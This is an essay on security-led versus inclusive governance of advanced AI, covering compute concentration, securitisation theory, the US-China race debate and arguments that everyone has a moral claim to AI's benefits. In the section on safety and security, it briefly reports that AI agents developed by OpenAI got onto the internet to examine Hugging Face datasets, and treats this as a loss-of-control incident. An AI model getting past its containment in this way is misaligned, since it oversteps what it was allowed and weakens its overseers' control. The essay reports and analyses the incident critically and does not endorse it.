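# Inclusive and security-led governance of advanced AI, and the distribution of its benefits

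## Who decides about advanced AI, and three meanings of inclusion

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems today and their expected successors. A handful of companies build these systems, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Governments increasingly treat the technology as a security matter. They limit who may use the strongest models and who may buy the chips that run them, and they treat cyberattacks and biological weapons as the most pressing risks. In this security-led governance, governments set priorities and decide whom to include based on the need to protect against hostile or catastrophic threats. Critics say this approach denies poorer countries and people with little power a say in the rules, leaves them exposed to the harms they actually face, and gives them only a small share of the benefits. Some critics call this securitisation, meaning that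 officials present an issue as a threat to survival to make exceptional measures acceptable. Defenders answer that security should come first because an engineered pandemic would kill poor people as readily as rich people.

In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had reviewed the security concerns and lifted the restrictions, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The US government made both decisions, which affected people to whom it is not accountable.

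### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Today's frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, summarise a court ruling and answer a medical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, explains that developers train these models by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These connection strengths are called the model's weights. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

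The same report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that training costs will reach a billion dollars by 2027. Few universities can afford that much, and few governments would be willing to spend it.

Much of the money goes on compute, the processing power that developers need to train a model and to run it whenever someone uses it. This power comes mostly from specialised chips. A country without them cannot build a frontier model or run one at scale on its own soil, so its people rent machines in other countries on terms that others set.

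A few companies and countries hold most of the world's AI compute. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips from the American company Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The UN's figures are probably more than a year old, since Epoch AI gives much the same split for May 2025, but the five American companies' growing share gives little reason to think that the rest of the world has caught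 up.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A government that wants to influence a frontier model can therefore put pressure on the chip designer, the data centre's owner or the model's developer, and in most cases all three answer to the US government. The amount of compute newcomers need to compete is also rising fast. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

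Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, offer a way around developers' control over access to advanced AI. For a ministry in Dhaka or a laboratory in Nairobi, they are the nearest thing to owning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits open-weight models with large research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources. It also lists features that worry security officials: nobody can recall the weights after release, users can remove safeguards more easily, and misuse happens on private machines that no company monitors. In early 2026, open models trailed the most advanced closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That lag is short, but users still need to find chips to run the models.

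### Who makes the decisions

Companies make the first decisions about advanced AI. They choose which models to train, who can use them, what to charge, and which languages to test them in. The United Nations panel notes that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds, which the developers define themselves.

National governments can overrule a company, as one did with its order to Anthropic. Their tools include ordinary law, their own purchases, and export controls, which are legal limits on transferring technology to foreign countries, firms or people. In practice these tools work only for governments that have frontier developers or chip firms on their territory, or a market too big for companies to abandon. The European Union relies on its market. Other countries tend to copy its rules, a pattern scholars call the Brussels Effect. Okolo and Raji object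 that these rules often overlook those countries' priorities.

Safety or security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. National law determines whether anybody has to act on their findings. Most countries could not staff such an institute today. The UN panel found that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

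International summits bring heads of government together with company executives and usually end in a non-binding declaration. The United Nations has had two AI bodies since 2025. One is the scientific panel of 40 experts, whose role UN News (2026) describes as scientific rather than regulatory. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all member states can speak. At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres gave that number in November, in a conversation in Barbados where he also said that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons".

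Bodies with broader membership have less power over advanced AI. Every country has a seat in the UN's Dialogue, but the Dialogue cannot delay a model's release, which a company's leadership can do within hours.

### A say, protection and a share

In September 2026 Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who is accountable when it does harm. These questions, reported in a Reuters story in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), are a good guide to what people mean when they ask for inclusion, because they are separate questions. Inclusive governance is rule-making that gives those affected a say, protection or a share of the benefits, and preferably all three.

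People have a say in AI when they have real influence over decisions about it, which is more than being consulted. A rough test is whether their objection could have changed the outcome. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets a stricter standard for calling a process democratic. It requires "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage of the decision, and warns against confusing this with making AI open and accessible. Real influence is hard to measure. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points out that only 6 of 40 surveyed countries have signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety, and treats this as a sign of poor representation. This is weak evidence, because a small state may sign a text it had no part in writing, and a powerful state may not sign because it doesn't need to.

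Protection means that those who govern AI count the harms a person faces and act on them. They can fail at either step, and either failure leaves people exposed to harm. A regulator that tests a chatbot's medical advice only in English will miss the dangerous answers it gives in Yoruba, but even a regulator that finds those answers may approve the chatbot anyway.

A share is a material benefit from AI, received through use, income, services or ownership. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to such a benefit. They distinguish this claim from any right to say how a technology is governed and from measures to control its risks. The terms used here follow the same three-way division.

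An older classification, from *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), identifies four separate aims that people call "AI democratisation": wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits, and wider influence over governance. Wider use and distribution of profits give people a share, influence over governance gives them a say, and participation in development gives them some of both. The paper treats protection as one reason for democratic governance rather than as a separate aim, expressing the hope that no community will suffer disproportionate harm.

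Three invented cases show how far the meanings can come apart.

Suppose the world's countries form a club to decide how companies test and release frontier models. The club consults every member, and the consultation is genuine: small states have more than once forced the large ones to rewrite a rule. But the club's charter does not mention money or access. The models earn their income in the two countries that built them, and most members cannot afford a subscription. Those members have a say and no share. (If the club merely took notes and carried on, they would not have a say either.)

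Suppose a single company owns the only frontier model, and its generous founder lets everyone use it for free in their own language and gives a tenth of the profits to clinics in poor countries. People then have a large share of the benefits, probably larger than any treaty would give them. But they have no say in these decisions, because the founder consults nobody, and they have no recourse if the founder decides to stop.

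The last case is a conscientious regulator. Its staff test every model for racial bias, usefulness to fraudsters who target the elderly, and bad advice in minority languages, and they block the models that fail. They have never held a hearing or answered a letter from the people they look after, who are included only in the sense that they are protected.

Even if the regulator does good work, it may well protect people better by giving them a say, because staff who never hear from people have to guess at what hurts them. According to allAfrica, a brief from the UN panel makes a similar point about languages. Models can be less safe in many languages, and countries that run tests in their own languages find failures that others miss. Someone could accept the whole definition of protection, though, and still doubt that giving people a say improves it, because that is a claim about cause and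 effect.

The three meanings of inclusion can also conflict. Seger and colleagues observe that a public with real influence might vote to restrict access to a risky system, so giving people more say could leave fewer of them able to use it. They give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which could also be used to design toxins. A licensed laboratory could run the tool for everybody's benefit, with the medicines going to anyone who needed them. Many people would then benefit from a tool that few could use, so counting users is a poor way to measure who benefits.

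### Poor countries and disadvantaged people

Who is excluded is a separate question from what they are excluded from, and participants in the debate often give two answers at once. One is the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific where most people live, usually called the Global Majority, or the Global South in many sources. The other is marginalised groups, meaning people with little power over decisions that affect them, such as minorities, migrants, the poor and speakers of neglected languages. These groups live in every country, including the United States.

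Okolo and Raji combine the two in one definition of the Global Majority, as countries that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation "and where communities have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, likewise ask for seats for experts both from developing countries and from underrepresented groups. Combining them is understandable, since the same people are often disadvantaged in both ways. But a country's seat at the UN belongs to its government, which may not represent minorities within the country. Gruver-Barr and LaForge mention biased facial recognition that harms minorities in Brazil, the United States and China, and a police ministry that uses such a system could not be expected to speak for the people it misidentifies.

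A new data centre can benefit a country while harming some of its people. A dry country might persuade a foreign company to build one and reserve part of its computing power for local universities and firms. At the level of countries, this would be a success, because the state would depend less on machines abroad, collect some tax, and gain bargaining power. But the cooling system would draw on the same water as nearby farming villages, whose residents might never use the computers. This example is hypothetical, but the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji summarise it, lists the possibility that data centres will threaten water supplies among the environmental risks of AI.

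A rich country can also share the benefits of AI among its own people without sharing them with other countries. If the United States taxed its AI companies to pay an income to workers who had lost their jobs, poor Americans would gain a share, but people in Bangladesh would receive nothing.

### Which inclusion each side has in mind

Defenders of security-led governance usually take inclusion to mean that everyone is protected. On this view, a rule that stops an engineered virus includes everyone, even people who had no say in the rule. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. It also reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of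 OpenAI and Anthropic, called for common standards and ways to verify what models can do. Bengio and Altman do not fit the protection view perfectly, because Bengio's worry about concentrated power is partly about who has a say, and Altman also spoke about the benefits of growth.

By inclusion, governments outside the leading AI powers mostly mean a say in the rules or a share of the benefits. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements from the same week. Barbados asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa wanted Africa to help write them. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Pakistan took the calls to slow down frontier AI seriously but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The governments did not share a single position.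 Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's future to "paranoia", India stressed each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina's president argued against any regulation in advance.

Critics who speak for marginalised groups often want protection too, but the two sides disagree about which harms count and who should decide. Gruver-Barr and LaForge complained that the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on misuse and loss of control, while biased scoring systems and precarious data-labelling work got far too little attention.

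Some demands don't fit under a single heading. In Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it should, and that the right to say "no more" had to be a condition of the sale. She was asking for protection that Barbados could trigger itself.

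## What makes governance security-led

Governance is security-led when a government sets its priorities and decides who gets access according to the risk of attacks and disasters. A security-led ministry would tighten control of model weights before it paid for medical chatbots, and it would ask whether a foreign hospital was trustworthy before asking how many patients it had. Adopting a security measure is not enough, since every government that regulates a technology worries about attacks and disasters. A kill switch of the kind Mottley wants, for example, would not by itself make Barbados's AI policy security-led.

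Securitisation is a narrower idea. The term comes from a theory with definite steps, though people sometimes use it to mean only that officials talk about security a lot.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security* (1998). Other scholars were debating whether poverty, migration and the environment were security issues, but these three examined how an issue comes to be treated as one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes their scale, which runs from issues that governments ignore, through political issues handled with budgets, laws and public argument, to securitised issues, where leaders claim the right to act outside the normal rules. Terrorism, for example, has led governments to suspend civil rights and build mass surveillance, while traffic, which kills many more people each year,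 has not.

An issue becomes securitised when a speaker with some authority declares that something faces a threat to its survival and an audience accepts the claim. That acceptance makes exceptional measures possible. Scholars call the threatened thing the referent object. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religion or the climate. A speaker who fails to persuade an audience has made only a "securitising move".

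Declaring something a security problem is itself part of what makes governance security-led. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compares the declaration to making a promise or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security problem "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

A securitised threat can still be real. As Baele and Thomson explain in *Securitization Theory*, the theory is used to study how people come to treat an issue as dangerous, and with what results, rather than whether it is objectively dangerous. Buzan and his colleagues thought the results were usually bad, because treating an issue as an emergency cuts debate short. Others disagreed, and the political theorist Rita Floyd developed criteria for when securitising an issue would be morally right. Critics who show that officials have securitised AI therefore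 still need to show that doing so was wrong.

### The four steps applied to AI

With AI, the speakers include the people who build the technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping warning the Chinese leadership of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges", but also OpenAI, which told the US government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned Congress in 2023 of "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security". The original theory allows for lobbyists among the speakers, but company heads are an odd case because they know more about the danger than almost anyone and also earn their living from the technology.

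People who treat AI governance as a security matter disagree about what is in danger. President Trump objected to his predecessor's AI safeguards, saying they would "threaten American technological leadership". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that humanity's control over its own future is at risk. Building AI faster is a form of defence if the danger is to American leadership, but it adds to the threat if the danger is to human control.

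Audiences sometimes reject claims that something is a security threat. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state-level AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May, but it never became law. Foreign audiences can also reject such claims. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) doubts that the American effort to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a threat will persuade European firms that have had good experience with that hardware.

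Most people never get the chance to refuse. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June 2026, a user in Dhaka was not part of any audience whose agreement the government needed. Lene Hansen, who works in the Copenhagen tradition, raised a related objection to the theory, that by studying what powerful people say, scholars can add to the silence of those most exposed to harm.

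The June order is also the clearest example of a drastic measure, but export controls are a long-established legal tool, so it is hard to say how exceptional the order was. Much security policy involves no dramatic announcement. Baele and Thomson report that later scholars found security growing through fences, shared databases and specialist institutions. In AI, the equivalents would be licence forms for chips and identity checks at cloud companies, which few people outside the industry read about.

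The effects of treating an issue as a security threat have a longer record in public health than in AI. Baele and Thomson summarise Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which found that the security label raised awareness and brought in funding. The label also favoured national responses over international cooperation, and moved the work towards military and intelligence bodies that could override patients' civil liberties. The parallel with AI is loose, because some of the people officials fear in AI really are hostile. But poor countries depend on cooperation more than rich ones do, so they would be the first to suffer from a loss of it.

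### Safety, security, and whose security

In English, "security" usually implies an adversary, such as a thief who wants the weights or a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen. "Safety" is broader, covering both these hostile acts and unintended harm, such as a chatbot getting a drug dose wrong or operators losing control of a system. The difference matters to engineers because adversaries, unlike accidental hazards, look for weak points and try another route when one is blocked.

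Loss of control falls awkwardly between the two. In July 2026 AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. No foreign enemy was involved, yet people called it a hack. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) objects that describing the agents as "rogue" presented a company's security failures as unpredictable quirks of behaviour, when existing law on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility could be applied. The objection is fair about blame, but it does less to show that existing law would have prevented the incident. Loss of control can still be a reason for security-led governance, because it can be catastrophic without anyone intending it.

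Security-led governance also varies in whose security it protects. National security protects a state and its ability to govern itself. International security concerns relations between states, above all whether they go to war. Human security, a term the UN Development Programme promoted in 1994, means people's safety from threats such as hunger, disease and repression. A ban on chip exports serves national security, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI accidents would serve international security. Neither would help a family whose food aid stops because of a faulty algorithm, which is a human security problem.

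Wæver distrusted the wider uses of "security". He argued that the word gets its meaning from the state, and that people would keep stretching it "until it encompasses the whole social and political agenda". He also thought that calling any issue a security matter means applying the state's habits of threat and defence to it. This is a problem for critics who want governments to treat discrimination or lost jobs as threats to human security, because the attention they win might also bring in a security ministry.

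### The word "safety" in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The distinction between safety and security is harder to keep in Chinese, where *anquan* means both. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure what governments mean by such words. They collected official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but they don't list all the documents.

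Their method treats a word's companions as a clue to its meaning. A computer passes a window 15 words wide over the text and records which terms appear in it together. Common words turn up next to everything, so the authors correct for frequency with a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict. If two words each appear in 10% of windows and appear together in 5%, they score about 0.54. The associated terms are then linked into a network for each jurisdiction. Degree centrality measures how many links a term has, and eigenvector centrality measures how well connected its neighbours are.

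| | Most linked term | Term with the best-connected neighbours | Closest companion of "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | high risk (0.367) | conformity assessment (0.455) | health (0.517) |
| US | risk (0.388) | education (0.437) | robustness (0.383) |
| China | *anquan* (0.286) | generated content (0.484) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China govern different things under the name of AI. On their reading, the EU certifies AI as a product, the United States manages it as an engineering risk sector by sector, and China controls it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They therefore think that agreement on principles will not produce coordination.

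The European result looks solid, but the American one doesn't. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the US texts, and "finance", supposedly part of the core of American governance, occurs six times. The paper's table puts "robustness" in 15 windows. Each window is 15 words wide and so passes over each word 15 times, which means "robustness" occurs only once. The figures for "employment", 16 mentions and 240 windows, fit the same arithmetic. The claim that American officials understand safety as robustness therefore rests on a single sentence. "Stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts. The US texts also include Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in 2025, so part of the American network is based on a policy no longer in force.

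Counting words can still show that two governments use a term in different contexts, and it can cover more text than most people would read. But it cannot show how officials apply a rule, as Guo and Zhang acknowledge, or whether an audience believed a threat. Their findings suggest that much AI policy in these years was still ordinary politics, although they start from the premise that all three powers have securitised AI. Certifying products and managing risk by sector are far from emergency measures.

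### State-led and company-led agendas

A security agenda can come from a government or a company. A government's decisions normally have a basis in law and can sometimes be challenged in court, although much of the reasoning stays secret. A company chooses which threats to address, sets its own thresholds and can change both. Max draws a related contrast between makers of commercial AI, who answer to regulators and public opinion, and those who build AI for defence and intelligence, who answer to the state. He proposes this as a way to classify systems and offers no data. The distinction may also be fading, because *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as having moved from commercial software to technology "viewed as strategic national assets".

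Each side also uses the other's agenda. Abiri describes what three AI companies asked for in their 2025 submissions to the White House. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership on national security and complained about a patchwork of state rules. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess powerful systems quickly and to remove regulatory barriers to deployment. Some of this is sensible, since 50 different sets of rules would be a burden for any company. But when a company offers help with security and asks for lighter regulation in the same document, it is difficult to tell which it wanted more.

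### Three hard cases

Suppose a company finishes a model, finds it very good at breaking into computer networks, and withholds it without any government order. If fear of attack is the real reason, this is security-led governance by a private body, because the company has decided on security grounds who may use the model. It isn't securitisation, since a firm that declines to sell a product breaks no rule and needs nobody's permission. Outsiders usually have only the company's word for its motives, and it may also be short of chips or afraid of lawsuits.

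Security-led governance can be inclusive. A treaty might ban a dangerous line of research, such as training models to design new pathogens. It would be security-led in that its priorities come from a catastrophic threat. But if small states helped to write it, parliaments ratified it after open debate and the same ban bound everyone, it would involve no emergency powers and exclude nobody because of nationality. People in poor countries would gain protection and some say in its terms. A ban that two powers wrote and imposed on everyone else would not be inclusive.

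An ordinary product-safety law is not security-led. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to show that they meet set standards before they sell them, and a firm that passes can enter the market wherever it comes from. European officials were thinking about more than faulty products, though, since "systemic risk" appears 132 times in the EU texts Guo and Zhang studied.

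### The case for putting security first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of the best-known versions of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and that many years of progress could then happen in about one, leading to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In his view, the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and China could steal the key advances because American laboratories guard their secrets badly. He concludes that the United States must lock down its laboratories and stay ahead. He wants a comfortable lead partly so that the leader can slow down and make its systems safe, a point his critics tend to overlook.

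Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share much of this diagnosis in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they reject an all-out race. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project, and that this threat should deter every state from trying to race ahead to dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to build up their own chip supply and to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, much as governments already do with materials for nuclear weapons.

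Neither work is mainly about poor countries. Concluding from them that security should come before inclusion requires another premise, that some losses are permanent. Nobody can recall stolen weights or undo an engineered pandemic, whereas a government that has shared the benefits too narrowly can share them more widely later. I think this is right for the worst catastrophes, and it would be strange to call a policy inclusive if it left everyone exposed to one. The argument is weaker for everything else that officials classify as security. A patient's death while waiting for a diagnostic tool is also permanent, and an advantage in power can be hard to reverse.

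Events up to 2026 have strengthened some of these premises and weakened others. The premise that AI will speed up AI research looks stronger than it did in 2024. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, say the early stages of this speedup are arguably already visible in the crucial role of coding agents. The Hugging Face incident has also made worries about containment harder to call speculative.

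A lasting lead looks less plausible. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure dates from early 2025, but open models were four months behind closed ones in early 2026, which also suggests that leads are short. Restrictions can probably give defenders some extra months to fix their software, which may well be worthwhile, but they are unlikely to produce the long, safe lead that Aschenbrenner hoped for.

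Specialists dispute whether advanced AI would give a state a decisive military advantage. James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even very capable AI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the attacker could never rehearse the operation and the defender could use decoys and keep systems off the network. He is more worried about individuals and small groups who get help with biological or chemical weapons. If he is right, the case for racing China is much weaker and the case for keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists is stronger. People who say "security first" often mean both policies, and they would do better to argue for them separately.

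### Racing and its critics

Abiri's main criticism is of the AI race. He argues that when politicians treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, choices with several reasonable answers become "binary questions of national survival", and leniency towards companies becomes the only patriotic option. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Securitisation normally gives the state more power over an industry, but here politicians cited the threat as a reason for the state to use less of it.

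According to Abiri, the argument for deregulation rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down badly, and that going faster without safeguards makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three. The evidence supports him on the first. His case against the second relies partly on studies of environmental law, which generally found small effects on competitiveness, but it isn't obvious that software companies would respond to regulation as carmakers do. He rejects the third because rivals soon obtain whatever the leader builds, including its dangerous abilities, so he thinks a country that drops its safeguards also puts itself at risk.

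He finds a milder version in China, where regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He admits that the Chinese evidence is circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private.

Other critics doubt that the race exists. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the story of a US-China race for dominance largely "a fiction", because hardly anyone outside the West promotes its stronger forms. It says the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. But a race can become real if enough people believe in it. Rendall and colleagues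 quote Trump, who declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who called in August for steps to "slow geopolitical rivals".

People in both parties hold this belief. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials talked about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but that every private conversation came back to beating China. This is a reporter's summary of what unnamed officials said, so it is weak evidence. But it matches critics' fear that the government knows about the other harms and ranks them below competition with China.

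Whether speed itself is dangerous remains an open question. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the long, uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues instead that rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety, and that companies are already doing so. I think Brundage has the stronger argument, because Kreps's depends on transparency and competitors have good reasons to hide what they are doing. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, start a war by racing, or win and then lose control of the AI. They see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they want Washington to work on safety both alone and with Beijing.

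Most of these critics object to the race more than to security. They want more protection against catastrophe, and Abiri's case for regulation is itself a security argument. Governments can also use complaints about exclusion to help their own side in the contest. At the UN Security Council in 2023, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technology of others.

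## Whether everyone has a moral claim to the benefits

A government that complains of being excluded from AI assumes that its people have some claim to what others are keeping from them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has such a claim. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would owe something if the argument is right.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could deliver a baby when a birth went wrong. Other surgeons had to rely on caesareans, which often killed the mother. The Chamberlens hid the forceps in bags and under drapes so that nobody could copy them, and kept the secret for more than three generations. In 1723 Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon who had independently invented a similar device, showed his to the public, and doctors began adopting it within a decade.

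In 1959 Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo patented the design but let every other carmaker use it for free. Estimates of the lives it has saved in the United States alone range from 250,000 to 350,000.

The two stories show how much can depend on an inventor's decision to share, but AI is a harder case. Volvo could give away the seat belt and still have a business because the belt was only one feature of the cars it sold, whereas a frontier model is most of what some AI companies have to sell. Sharing a frontier model also carries the risk that someone could use it to attack a city.

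### What the claim includes

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's "Central Claim" is that advanced technologies belong to all of humanity, meaning that each person "has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use", including people who did nothing to help build them. To benefit materially, a person must receive goods or services they can actually enjoy. A free chatbot therefore does not benefit the two billion people without internet access unless it helps them indirectly, for instance through a better-run clinic. Money from the profits would also count. The Central Claim applies to technologies that would transform many parts of life and could do enormous good if people distributed and used them well.

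The claim is only to a share of the benefits, not to a role in decisions, and the shares need not be equal. Inventors may earn more, and people in desperate need may have stronger claims than those who are comfortable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only the idea that some people may keep the benefits entirely to themselves. They don't specify how much each person should get or how the benefits should be distributed, and an ordinary market would be enough if prices didn't exclude people. This makes the claim easier to defend but harder to use against a company, which could say its free basic version already satisfies it.

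The claim is also what philosophers call *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts for something but stronger considerations can outweigh it.

### The human rights argument

Everyone has a right to the essentials of a minimally decent life, such as food, health care and education. Technology is often the only way or the best practical way to provide them. People who lack these essentials therefore have a claim to the technology that would help them get them.

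This argument has some support in law. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought countries needed access to science in order to develop. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, made a similar right binding on the states that joined it.

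The legal right may be broader than the moral claim. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) points out that the French, Spanish and Russian versions of Article 27 speak of a right to participate in scientific progress. The Committee concludes that people have a right to take part in decisions about the direction of science as well as to share in its benefits. It also holds that states must supervise how the multinational companies they control behave abroad. But the Committee's interpretations don't bind states as the Covenant does, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. The Committee also complains that science is among the parts of the Covenant that governments report on least.

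One objection is that poor people need things like clean water and antibiotics more than they need AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary for most human rights, but reply that the content of a right changes with the technology of the age. A child born in 1850 had no right to a measles vaccine, because none existed. If AI becomes the normal way to get a diagnosis, the right to health care will come to include it.

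The argument covers anyone whose basic needs are unmet, and their claim ends once those needs are met. On the usual view, the duty to meet those needs falls first on a person's own government. If that government can't or won't help, the duty passes to richer states and others with the means, which could include AI companies. Another view is that companies have such duties from the start, with some freedom in how they fulfil them.

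### The argument from doing good

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people ought to do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. Developers of advanced technology can often do this by spreading its benefits widely, so they ought to. The argument doesn't depend on the more demanding view, held by some philosophers, that everyone must always do whatever has the best results overall. The principle covers every kind of benefit, not just basic needs, and places the duty directly on whoever controls the technology.

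Critics can answer that the cost is not small, since frontier models are so expensive to develop. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that costs should be compared with the gains, which could be vast. The cost of building a model is also separate from the cost of sharing it. Once a company has trained a model, it pays only for the computing power needed to answer each extra user's requests. Translating a leaflet for a nurse is cheap, but running an agent that writes software all day for a business is expensive. The argument therefore supports wide access more firmly for light uses than for heavy ones.

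The premise also doesn't establish the Central Claim. A rich man who ought to give to charity does wrong if he gives nothing, but it doesn't follow that any particular stranger has a right to his money. Similarly, developers might have a duty to do good with AI without everyone having a claim to the benefits.

### Luck and nationality

It is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Nobody chooses where to be born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Technology can narrow such gaps or widen them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fortunate have a responsibility to use advanced technology to make life chances fairer. This responsibility applies to all advanced technologies and continues after basic needs are met, for as long as luck leaves some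 people with worse prospects. Philosophers disagree about whether it belongs mainly to states or also to individuals and companies.

In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, the philosopher David Miller (2005) disputes this argument's step from luck to injustice. The common description of nationality as "morally arbitrary" can mean that people aren't responsible for their nationality, which is usually true, or that nationality shouldn't affect how others treat them, which needs a separate argument. People born with a disability aren't responsible for it either, but almost everyone thinks it should affect how much help they get.

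Miller also denies that valuing all human lives equally requires treating everyone the same. It is equally bad whichever child goes missing, but a father will spend every hour searching for his own daughter and may rightly do less for a child in another town. He must still call the police if he knows something useful about the other child. Miller thinks fellow citizens have similar special ties because they make decisions together and insure one another against illness and unemployment.

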